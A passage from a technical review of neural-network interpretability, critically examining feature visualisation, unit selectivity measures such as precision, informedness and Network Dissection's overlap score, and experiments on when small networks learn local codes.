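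At each layer, the researchers measured the similarity of two images by correlating their activations. They rescaled the correlations so that two photographs score 1 on average if they are from the same category and 0 if they are from different categories. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, a synthesised image and photographs of its own category scored about 0. The image made for the "cat" output was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

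Some difference between the responses to synthesised images and photographs is harmless in early layers, which respond to edges and textures, since a synthesised cat may have unnatural colours and still have the right shape. However, the mismatch extended into layers that researchers had described as detecting parts of objects. This is good evidence that the synthesised images reach the output by a different route.

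Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes natural input. That goes a little too far. Participants in the earlier experiment used synthesised images of hidden units to predict responses to photographs with 82% accuracy, so the images evidently have something in common with the photographs that excite a unit. The comparison of paths also covered one network, one method of synthesis and only output units. But it does show that a synthesised image is not a faithful sample of the inputs a unit normally handles.

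### What a maximum can reveal about a function

The third part of *Don't trust your eyes* is a mathematical argument. It assumes a perfect search that finds the inputs that activate a unit most and least, along with the two activations. The theorems concern how well anyone could then predict the unit's activation for another input.

Without further information, one can always guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. The same is true of functions that only ever rise as their inputs rise. Take two units with a single input x between 0 and 1:

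f(x) = x²⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so they share the same preferred input and the same least preferred input. But at x = 0.5, f is about a millionth and g is almost 1. Someone who knows only the extremes cannot tell whether the unit's response to x = 0.5 is near its minimum or its maximum.

Assuming the function is linear helps only if there is a single input. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. If every input vector instead had to have length 1, the preferred inputs would be proportional to the weights and would distinguish the two functions.

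These theorems concern guarantees that must hold in the worst case. A trained network may be far from the worst case, and the prediction experiments show that preferred images often help. But the theorems show why a sharper or more natural image cannot solve the problem by itself, since even the true maximum does not determine how the unit responds to other inputs.

### Better priors, more examples and narrower claims

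Researchers who use synthesised images have answered some of these criticisms by improving the search. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They found that the older method put far too much fine detail into images for a vision transformer, which MACO prevents by fixing the frequency spectrum. *Sparks of Explainability* reports a version of the covered-square test, with 174 participants and three networks, in which both the visualisation method and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. The quality of the search therefore matters, and results for one method may not apply to others.

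*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds more directly to the finding about different paths. Its search starts from a real photograph and raises the activation while penalizing large changes to the activations in an earlier layer. This produces the same photograph with certain details exaggerated. These images pass the comparison of paths, and even resemble photographs of their category more closely than those photographs resemble each other. The penalty partly ensures this result, because it keeps the early activations close to those of a photograph.

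The same work also tested whether people could predict a unit's responses to photographs unlike its usual top examples. Chance was 50%, and people scored 50.3% with no explanation, 55.9% with top-activating photographs and 58.4% with exaggerated ones. The researchers report a significant advantage for their method, but the gap between the two kinds of image is small compared with the standard errors of about five points. The method can also add features that were not in the original photograph. When the search maximised the "school bus" output, a photograph of an iguana turned into something like a school bus, although the iguana had suppressed that output. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends adding a map that shows which areas of the original photograph affected the unit.

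Another reply is that one image was never meant to be enough and researchers should look at several. This is right, and Borowski and colleagues found that people did better with nine images than with one. But participants in the covered-square test already saw nine synthesised images chosen to be diverse, and these helped no more than photographs did. A mixture of five photographs and four synthesised images was no better either.

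The strongest defence of preferred images is the more modest claim that they suggest hypotheses to test. Chris Olah and colleagues, whose 2017 method most of these tests used, wrote at the time that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". A synthesised image can suggest that a unit detects curves, and a researcher can then check this by measuring the unit's response to curves of many shapes and angles. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using the images to explore a network, but not to confirm a conclusion about it.

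*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) combines synthesised images with photographs drawn at random from ten equal intervals between zero and a feature's maximum activation. Sampling the whole range shows how a feature behaves far below its maximum, which the photographs that activate it most cannot show. The paper also uses artificial curves to test suspected curve detectors.

Zhou and colleagues point out another weakness of top photographs. Strong activations are rare, so most of the photographs above any cut-off are only just above it. A slight change to the cut-off can therefore replace many of them and suggest a different meaning for the unit. They showed this mathematically and in a simulation with two-dimensional data, so it remains unclear how often the effect misleads people about real units.

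### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Görgün and colleagues showed 58 participants images made with *VITAL*, the 2025 method that matches a synthetic image to the statistics of real ones. Participants rated how well images of output units fitted the category name, and how well images of hidden units matched the photograph crops that most activate those units. They also described the images of output units in their own words. The researchers report higher ratings for VITAL than for MACO, and descriptions much closer to the correct category.

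The free descriptions are the most convincing part, because the participants had no label to guide them. The ratings for hidden units are partly circular, because *VITAL* makes each image by starting from photographs that excite the unit and reproducing the distribution of activations they cause. Asking whether the image resembles such photographs mainly tests whether the method works as designed. The method also does not maximise the unit's activation, so its images are not preferred stimuli in the strict sense.

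Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They studied features instead of single neurons. Sparse autoencoders had learned these features from six vision transformers. Each participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

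The typical click scored between 71 and 86, depending on the network, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the most active point. People could therefore often locate a feature in an unfamiliar photograph. But their confidence was a poor guide to their success. When describing features, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, the network with the lowest score for clicks. Everyone saw synthesised images and photographs together, so the study cannot show how much the synthesised images contributed.

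### Recognisable images and local codes

A recognisable preferred image is not evidence for a local code, even if viewers score well on these tests. The cat image that Le and colleagues synthesised was easy to recognise, but the unit that preferred it was a mediocre cat detector. Viewers can predict a unit's response to cats without knowing what else activates it or how many other units also respond to cats.

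An unrecognisable image is equally weak evidence for a distributed code. A classifier's output units are local by design, yet their preferred images can be very confusing. Görgün and colleagues gave such images, drawn by two methods, MACO and *VITAL*, to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. For ResNet-50, CLIP identified the right category in 13% of MACO's images and 67% of *VITAL*'s. For a large vision transformer, the figures were 4% and 68%. In each comparison, the units and their code stayed the same and only the drawing method changed.

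## Measuring a unit's selectivity over a whole dataset

A preferred stimulus shows only what activates a unit most. To find out how the unit responds to everything else, researchers pass a large labelled dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for every image, and measure how well the activation separates one class from all the others. Different selectivity measures often disagree. Many hidden units in image networks count as detectors of lamps, buses or butterflies by some measures, but none do by others.

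### How the measures work

Most measures compare the images that activate a unit above some threshold with the images that activate it below that threshold. For a class A, TP is the number of class members above the threshold and FN is the number below it. FP and TN are the corresponding counts for images outside the class. μA is the unit's mean activation for members of the class, and μ¬A is its mean activation for all other images.

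| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of the images above the threshold that belong to the class |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of the class that lies above the threshold |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of the other images that lie below the threshold |
| Informedness | recall + specificity − 1 | Recall minus the share of other images above the threshold |
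| Recall at perfect precision | recall at the lowest threshold with FP = 0 | Share of the class that activates the unit more than every other image does |
| Localist selectivity | lowest activation in A > highest activation outside A | Yes or no: every member lies above every non-member |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | (μA − μ¬A) / (μA + μ¬A) | Difference between the two means, relative to their sum |

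Researchers usually calculate precision for the 60 or 100 images that activate a unit most, and report informedness at the threshold that maximizes it.

Precision, unlike recall and specificity, depends on how common the class is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs show cats, and that 9 of these and 99 of the other 990 activate a unit above its threshold. Recall and specificity are both 0.9, so informedness is 0.8, which seems high. But only 9 of the 108 photographs above the threshold show cats, so precision is about 8%.

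The class-conditional mean, which Ari Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no threshold. A score of 0.9 means that the average member of the class activates the unit 19 times as strongly as the average non-member. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) constructed cases in which this score misleads. A unit that responds to one image in a class of 100, and to nothing else, gets a perfect score of 1. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to every member of one class, gets about 0.06, even though it passes the localist test. A related measure, d′, divides the difference between the means by the average spread of activations within the two groups. It would give the second unit a high score if activations varied little within each group. *End-to-end topographic networks as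 models of cortical map formation* uses d′ to find units for faces, places and tools.

### Object detectors in a scene network

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) uses precision to make the best-known case for object detectors. It compares two networks with the same architecture. One had learned to classify the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet into 1,000 categories, most of them objects and animals. The other had learned to classify 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any labels for the objects in them.

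For each unit, the researchers selected the 60 images that activated it most, out of about 200,000. To estimate the region the unit responds to, they covered small squares of these images at about 5,000 positions, one at a time, and looked at where the activation changed. They then cut that region out of each image. Online workers described in their own words what the 60 cut-outs had in common and marked any that did not fit the description. A unit's precision is the share of cut-outs that fitted. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%.

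In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, which has 256 units, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Another 115 did not detect objects. Each lamp unit preferred a different type of lamp, and the units for people differed in the size of the figures or what they were doing. Several units therefore detected the same kind of object, but with different preferences. The researchers described objects as a distributed code for scenes, because a bed or a lamp can appear in many kinds of room.

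The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for recognising a scene, and at 0.54 with how common the object was. This is good evidence that training on scenes produces units that respond to objects. But a precision score based on the top 60 images leaves out the lamps that activate the unit weakly or not at all. The workers also chose each label after seeing the images, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

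### Overlap with labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled Broden, a dataset of about 60,000 images with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. Their method has four steps:

1. Pass all the images through the network and record the unit's grid of activations for each.
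2. Set the threshold so that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed it.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry a given label.

The score is the intersection over union, with both counts summed over the dataset:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since M and L, if they are the same size, need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Bau and colleagues gave no reason for the threshold, that their best published examples score only about 0.3, and that only a small fraction of units pass even in the network they rated most interpretable.

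The number is still well above chance. A unit and an unrelated concept that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes, far fewer concepts had a match than with the original units. Even a faultless unit can score low, because the method marks only 0.5% of the positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that fires only inside it cannot score more than about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank. This justifies using the score to compare networks, but not calling an individual unit a bus detector. Nor does it justify *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) calling a unit with an overlap of 9.0% an airplane detector.

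The researchers checked the labels with human raters. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, raters accepted people's own descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions, while raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%, because Broden had too few names for simple patterns. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges that a unit scores badly if it responds to something Broden does not name. The method also keeps only the best label for each unit, which can hide a second meaning. For example, one unit in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) responded to both horses and dogs.

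### Several measures on the same units

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied the measures to one network, AlexNet. Using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, they recorded the activations of 233 channels in its last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 units in the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the one after that (fc7). Each unit in fc6 and fc7 receives input from the entire layer below.

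None of these units was localist. The other measures gave very different results for the same units. In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487, about two thirds, had a class-conditional mean selectivity above 0.9. But the highest recall at perfect precision in any hidden layer was 0.08. The unit with this score had a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies, yet at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs did.

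In this comparison, the class-conditional mean is poor evidence for a local code because it hardly distinguishes a unit's best class from its second best. In fc7, the average unit scored 0.848 for its best class and 0.831 for its second best. One fc7 unit scored 0.94 for its best class, although that class supplied only 11 of its top 100 images. Another scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans. Many units have an activation of zero for most photographs, which makes μ¬A small, so a few strong responses are enough to give a class a high score.

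### The monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues examined unit 1199 in fc6 most closely. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies. This precision of 0.98 makes it a monarch butterfly detector by the 75% criterion that Zhou and colleagues used. Its class-conditional mean selectivity is 0.92 and its highest informedness is 0.82.

The researchers reject that description because only 59 of the dataset's 1,241 monarchs are among the top 60 images, a recall of 5%. This low recall is not evidence against the unit, since even a perfect monarch detector could fit only 60 monarchs into its top 60. The spread of activations across all the monarchs, which the top 60 images don't reveal, is much better evidence. These activations cover the unit's whole range, from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39.2, and 72 monarchs have an activation of exactly zero. The examples the researchers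 show at zero are clearly recognisable as monarchs.

Gale and colleagues also report that more than 99% of the images above the unit's best informedness threshold are false alarms, meaning that they are not monarchs. This figure is one minus precision, as their explanation of the result makes clear. They define the false-alarm rate differently, as the share of non-monarch images that are above the threshold, but if that share were 99%, informedness could not exceed 0.01.

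That share is bound to be high, because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. A unit that responded to every monarch and to just 10% of the other photographs would have at most 1,241 hits and about 72,000 false alarms, so about 98.3% of the images above its threshold would show something else. For hits to equal false alarms, it would have to reject 99.8% of the other photographs. The actual unit's informedness and the 72 monarchs with zero activation imply that at most about 12% of the other images exceed its threshold. False alarms can then make up at most about 98.7% of the images above the threshold, slightly less than the reported figure.

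The figure shows that if we know only that this unit is above the threshold, the photograph very probably does not show a monarch. By Thorpe's test, which requires a unit's activity to be interpretable on its own, the unit is therefore not a local code for monarchs at that threshold. The unit is still selective, since a monarch is at least seven times as likely as another photograph to exceed the threshold. Later layers also receive the unit's actual activation, not just whether it exceeds a threshold that a researcher chose. An activation at the very top of the range is nearly conclusive evidence of a monarch, while a moderate one is weak evidence without the activations of other units.

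Recall at perfect precision is too strict a test on its own, because one odd photograph among 720,000 can ruin a unit's score. In the 2019 version of their work, Gale and colleagues applied this measure to the output layer, which is local by design. Before the final step that turns the network's outputs into probabilities, the average output unit had a recall of about 5%, and the goldfinch unit had 8.4%, almost the same as the best hidden unit. After that step, the average rose to about 80%, but only 10% of the units were strictly localist. The absence of localist units in the hidden layers is therefore weaker evidence against local coding than it first appears. The activation plots are more informative. Nearly all goldfinches activate their output unit more than most other images do, whereas the monarchs are scattered over the hidden unit's entire range.

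Gale and colleagues suggest a more reasonable standard, that an object detector should have some threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They conclude that even the most selective hidden units respond to too few members of a class, or to too many other images, to be called object detectors.

### Parts, textures and broader categories

This conclusion concerns ImageNet's categories, and a unit may be selective for something that isn't one of them. The categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a unit that responded equally to all dogs and to nothing else would have low precision for every breed. Gale and colleagues calculated precision using the most common ImageNet category among a unit's top images, whereas Zhou and colleagues had let people write labels such as "blue" or "vertical lines". With the stricter method, units in AlexNet's hidden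 layers had an average precision of only 10 to 15% over their top 100 images. The choice of labels probably explains much of the difference between this result and the earlier work, in which 60% of units passed the 75% criterion.

The butterfly unit could detect a pattern perfectly. Suppose it responds to dark lines on a bright background, and 90% of monarch photographs and 8% of the others contain them. Its informedness for monarchs would be 0.82, and about 98% of the images above its threshold would be false alarms, even though it detected the pattern without error. Gale and colleagues accept a similar explanation, writing that the unit responds to unknown features that occur more often in monarchs than in other categories.

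This is possible, but it should not count as evidence for a local code until somebody identifies the feature. Spratling and Johnson object that a researcher can make any unit count as local by inventing a name for whatever activates it. A fair test needs a label that people can apply to new images without looking at the unit's response.

Broden provides such labels for many parts and textures, but a matching label can still exaggerate a unit's selectivity. Gale and colleagues used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from three bus categories, to check units that *Network Dissection* had labelled as bus detectors. For each of three networks, the table gives the results for a unit with the highest overlap score for buses.

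| Network and training data | Overlap score | Buses in top 100 | Buses that activate the unit | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 45 | 99% | 64% |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 27 | 100% | 91% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 | 99% | 82% |

A random choice of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 buses on average, so the first two units strongly favour buses. A second VGG-16 unit with the same overlap score had 53 buses in its top 100. But none of these units comes close to responding only to buses. The last unit's mean activation for buses is about three times its mean for other images, yet its top 100 contains no buses. Some photographs with other labels may have a bus in the background, which would make the units look less selective than they are, but that can hardly explain a complete absence of buses. The test is convincing evidence that an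 overlap score above 0.04 does not make a unit a bus detector.

### What people recognise in the synthesised images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether units with recognisable preferred images are selective. They used the *Plug & Play* generator to make 100 images for each of 3,299 units. In an online experiment, 333 people looked at sets of these images and said whether the images in each set had an object, animal or place in common, naming it if so. Five or six people judged each set.

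| Result | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in which at least 80% of viewers saw a common object | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of these, units whose name matched the class of the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of these, units whose name matched the class with the highest class-conditional mean selectivity | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

For one conv5 unit, everyone saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean selectivity was "monitor". The percentages for conv5 are very uncertain because 4.3% of its 256 units is only 11 units.

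The instructions were to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect stripe detector would have failed. About 40% of the output units also failed, although each has an assigned category. The low figures for hidden units therefore do not mean that over 95% of them respond to an incoherent mixture. The weak match with the most active class is a more useful result, because it shows that even when people agree about what a hidden unit's synthesised images show, that object is often not the main subject of the photograph that activates the unit most.

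### Later tests of the measures

In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the same group at Bristol, Martin (2021) compared several measures on a wider range of models. He found that common measures bunch many units together at the top or bottom of the scale. He also removed units and found that the class that depended most on a unit was rarely the one for which that unit was most selective.

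Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, proposed two simple checks and applied them to 18 measures. They took a unit's correct label and either randomly removed it from half of the images that had it, or doubled the number of images that had it by adding it to others at random. A reliable measure should score the altered label lower in both cases. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed.

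Precision, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, never fell when they added labels. If a unit responds only to pets, all its top images show pets, but they also all show animals, so precision cannot be used to choose between the two labels. A measure that appears to be equivalent to informedness often failed to fall when they removed labels. In the butterfly example, informedness would barely change if half of the monarchs lost their label at random, because recall would stay about the same and specificity would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

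Informedness is therefore a poor guide to how specific a unit is. If 3% of the other photographs showed insects, a perfect insect detector would have an informedness of 0.97 for monarchs, higher than the 0.91 of the best unit in AlexNet. Gale and colleagues were right that precision overstates selectivity, but the measure they recommend can give a unit a high score for one class when the unit detects a much broader one.

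Intersection over union passed both checks, which supports Bau and colleagues' choice of score but not their cut-off. For whole photographs, the butterfly unit scores 59/1,242, or about 0.05, when only its top 60 images count as active. It scores below 0.02 at the threshold that maximizes its informedness. A threshold between these two might give a higher score. Researchers still use the 0.04 cut-off, now often for learned combinations of units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) counted 407 of 512 learned directions in ResNet18 as interpretable by this standard.

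*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) extends the search beyond images to TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave it hospital records, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each code, they ranked the neurons by how much information their activations carry about it, and gave each neuron a "surprisal" of −log p, where p is the share of neurons that do at least as well. A neuron's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by its total surprisal for all codes. The highest value was 0.73 out of 1, for congenital malformations, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. They note that the score covers only the concepts on the list, and that a shorter list tends to raise it.

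Neuroscientists often use a looser standard, under which a unit is face-selective if it responds significantly more to faces than to any other category tested. In the preprint *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in all 36 trained networks they tested, but none in 20 untrained networks at their strict threshold. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* had reported in 2021 that untrained networks contain units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a looser threshold, Dipani and Ratan Murty also found some selective units in untrained networks, but those units did not consistently show the same preferences on new images. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* likewise checks candidate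 units on several image sets, so that the result does not depend on a single set.

A unit can pass such a test whether it responds only to faces or just slightly more to faces than to everything else, so passing is weak evidence about the code. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared the full pattern of responses to 515 photographs. Face-selective regions in different people's brains responded almost identically, with a typical correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise. The best network's face-selective units fell 0.32 short of the human level, even though they also preferred faces.

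## Training small networks to find when local codes appear

Experimenters can choose a small network's task, present every possible input and record every hidden unit, which they can't do with a brain or a large image model. From 2014, psychologists led by Jeffrey Bowers at the University of Bristol trained small networks to find out which tasks produce local codes. Local units appeared under some conditions, but most hidden units remained hard to interpret. The group's main explanation later failed a test by one of Bowers's doctoral students.

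### The dispute over localist models

In the 1980s, the parallel distributed processing (PDP) school of Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton began to model language and memory with networks that learn their own hidden representations. Mike Page objected in a 2000 "localist manifesto" that models of the mind should include units for particular words or faces. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) restates his definition of a localist model. A model of word recognition is localist if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. The unit may also respond, but more weakly, to similar words, several units may represent the same word, and the model may use distributed codes for other things.

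This definition is easy to satisfy because it relies on preferred stimuli. In the earlier four-unit distributed code for a cat, a car, a cup and a tree, each object is the preferred stimulus of one unit. That code would count as localist if judged by activations alone, even though every object activates every unit. Page adds that the unit's maximal activation must serve to indicate that the word is present, but recording the unit's activity cannot establish this.

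Page used the same tolerance for weaker responses to dispute the conclusion of a well-known 1996 study that faces have a distributed code. In that study, Abbott, Rolls and Tovée recorded from 14 face cells in monkeys and found that the number of faces that could be told apart from the cells' responses grew exponentially with the number of cells. Page argues that a cell for his great-aunt would respond more to his grandmother, who looked like her, than to the wrestler Giant Haystacks, so the cell carries information even about faces it does not represent. He reports that a simulated localist network for 110 faces reproduces the pattern in the monkey data, so exponential growth cannot show which code the brain uses.

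In 2009, Bowers defended grandmother cells. He argued that the highly selective cells found in brains are compatible with localist models. In his view, what matters is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", and a neuron can respond to several things while coding for only one. For example, the unit for "blue" in the reading model becomes partly active for "blur" but still codes only for "blue". He also regarded dense codes, in which many units each respond to unrelated things, as a core claim of PDP, so it would count against the theory if PDP networks learned local codes.

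Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers never defines "codes for". They suggest he means where a network stores its knowledge, which depends on its connections, not its activity. Removing the unit for "time" from the reading model would erase the model's knowledge that "time" is a word, even though the word would still activate the units for its four letters. A recording shows what activates a cell, but not what the brain would lose without it. So a cell can strongly prefer one stimulus even when the code is distributed. They also deny that PDP favours dense codes. They think training tends to produce dense activity when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser activity when the mapping is less regular.

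Plaut and McClelland's main objection to localism is that it is hard to decide what a unit should stand for. Nobody has a unit for a slice of toast they have never seen. One unit for all toast would ignore differences that sometimes matter. If there were a unit for every past slice, recognising a new slice would draw on many units together, and the knowledge would no longer be local. This is a good argument against localism as a general theory of recognition, but it does not rule out single units for some familiar things.

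Plaut and McClelland value PDP networks because training, not the modeller, determines the representations. Bowers used the same method to answer them. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) reason that if such a network learns a local code, the code probably helps with the task. They thought that local codes made it easier to keep several things in mind at once.

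### The superposition catastrophe

Martin illustrates the problem with an example Frank Rosenblatt published in 1961. Four units signal a triangle, a square, something at the top and something at the bottom. When two shapes appear at once, their patterns add together.

| | Triangle | Square | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle at the top | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square at the bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
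| **Sum** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square at the top | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle at the bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two scenes have the same sum, so no later layer can distinguish them. A local code with one unit for each combination of shape and place avoids this. With the units in the order triangle-top, triangle-bottom, square-top and square-bottom, the sums are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding patterns in this way is the older sense of superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies an unrelated sense.

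A distributed code can avoid the catastrophe. In the earlier four-unit distributed code, the patterns for a cat and a cup add up to (1.4, 1.5, 1.4, 1.5), while those for a car and a tree add up to (1.5, 1.4, 1.5, 1.4). The difference is small, but a later layer could detect it if there were little noise. More generally, if no pattern in a set is a weighted sum of the others, every combination has a unique total. In *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks to support cognitive superposition*, Garagnani (2024) points out that infinitely many pairs of vectors can add up to the same total. But a network only has to distinguish between the patterns it uses.

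### Recalling lists of words

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*. They used a recurrent network, whose hidden layer receives its own previous activations along with each new input, and trained it to hold several words at once, regardless of their order. The network developed units selective for letters and for whole words, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words.

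In 2015, Bowers and colleagues tested whether such a network could also recall words it had never seen. Each word had an opening consonant, a vowel and a closing consonant, with ten options for each, so there were 1,000 possible words. The network had an input unit and an output unit for each of the 30 letters, and 200 hidden units. In the list conditions, it received up to nine words in a row and had to reproduce them in order. The researchers stopped training when it could recall lists of six familiar words about half the time, which is roughly human performance.

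They then presented all 1,000 words one at a time and gave each hidden unit a selectivity score for each letter, a numerical version of the yes-or-no localist test. The score is the lowest activation for any word with the letter minus the highest activation for any word without it, with a maximum of 1.

| Training vocabulary | Presentation | Training trials | Units scoring above 0.1 | Units scoring 0.5 or more | Recall of new words |
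|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | One at a time | Up to 1 million | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| 300 words | One at a time | Up to 1 million | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 words | Lists | 3 million | 0 | 0 | Very poor |
| 300 words | Lists | 15 million | 33 | 14 | Excellent |

Selective units appeared only when the network learned lists from the large vocabulary. The 33 units covered 23 of the 30 letters. Four of them were less active for one letter than for all the others. The best unit, for "i", scored 0.99. In five repetitions of the experiment, an average of 23.8 units passed the lower threshold and 12.4 passed the higher one, again only in this condition.

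Bowers and colleagues attribute the pattern to how ambiguous the sums are. A vocabulary of 30 words has only 435 possible pairs, so the network can handle an ambiguous sum by guessing the most likely familiar words, but this makes it fail with new words. With 300 words there are 44,850 pairs, and guessing no longer works. The network then learns separate units for letters, which also let it recall new letter combinations. The researchers predicted that earlier memory networks that failed with new items would have distributed codes and that those that succeeded would have local ones, and they report that both predictions held.

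The network that learned local codes also trained for five times as long as the other list network, which could explain some of the difference. It also did not have to develop a local code for letters from scratch, because the input layer already had one. But the input layer was the same when words were presented one at a time, and no local units appeared in that case. In Plaut and McClelland's terms, the code is local for letters and distributed for words, so there is no "grandmother cell" for each word.

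Bowers and colleagues also removed the selective units one at a time. Removing one of the 29 units that became more active for their letter made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words containing that letter and on almost none of the others. But a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. Removing the "i" unit with a score of 0.99 had no effect, while removing another "i" unit, with a score of 0.42, made the network fail on every word with an "i". Averaging the published figures gives a failure rate of 16% for the 14 most selective units and 33% for the other 15. Duplicate units may explain some of these results, but the only selective unit for "x" scored 0.86 and was also dispensable. These results support Plaut and McClelland's distinction between what activates a unit and what the unit contributes to the network's performance.

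### A failed replication

Bowers's student Martin repeated the 2014 experiment and extended it to LSTMs, a more complex kind of recurrent network. He found that greater pressure from the superposition catastrophe did not produce more highly selective units. According to Garagnani, Martin's network gave the correct output for any combination of superposed patterns without developing such units.

*Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* (Vankov and Bowers, 2017) summarises the earlier argument by Bowers and his colleagues as a claim that networks need local codes to solve the superposition problem. A single network that solves it with a distributed code refutes that claim. The five repetitions in 2015 still suggest that local units can arise reliably under one set of conditions, but holding several things at once cannot be enough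 to produce them.

### Local codes without lists

In a feed-forward network, activity passes once from input to output, so the network does not have to hold a list in memory. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, surveyed the conditions under which such networks learn local codes. They made artificial inputs of 500 bits in ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 positions, and every member of the class had ones in all 50. In the standard version, a third of the other 450 positions were ones, placed at random. A simple unit can detect a class perfectly in these data by adding up the 50 positions in its block. The total is 50 for every member of the class and about 17 for a typical input from another class.

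The networks had one hidden layer and learned to classify every input correctly. Local units usually made up between 0 and 10% of the hidden layer. Their number was highest in networks with 1,000 hidden units, while their share of the layer was highest in networks with 500. Across 220 training runs, the standard network had between 8 and 34 local units per run, with an average of 18.

Smaller training sets produced more local units, as did sparser random bits, which made the shared block stand out. Corrupting the block by turning some of its ones into zeros produced fewer. According to the curve that Gale and colleagues fitted for 500 hidden units, 10% corruption roughly halves the number of local units. At about 40% corruption, none remained. Using local outputs, with one output unit per class, also greatly reduced the number of local hidden units. The researchers had expected that such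 outputs might induce local codes in the hidden layer, so they mostly used distributed outputs.

They also tested dropout, which temporarily switches off a random share of hidden units during training. At a rate of 90%, the average number of local units rose to 74, but the more usual rates of 20% and 50% gave 16 and 21, close to the standard 18. The researchers suggest that duplicate local units protect against this kind of noise. Dropout removes part of a fully distributed code every time, but it affects a local code only when it switches off that code's own unit.

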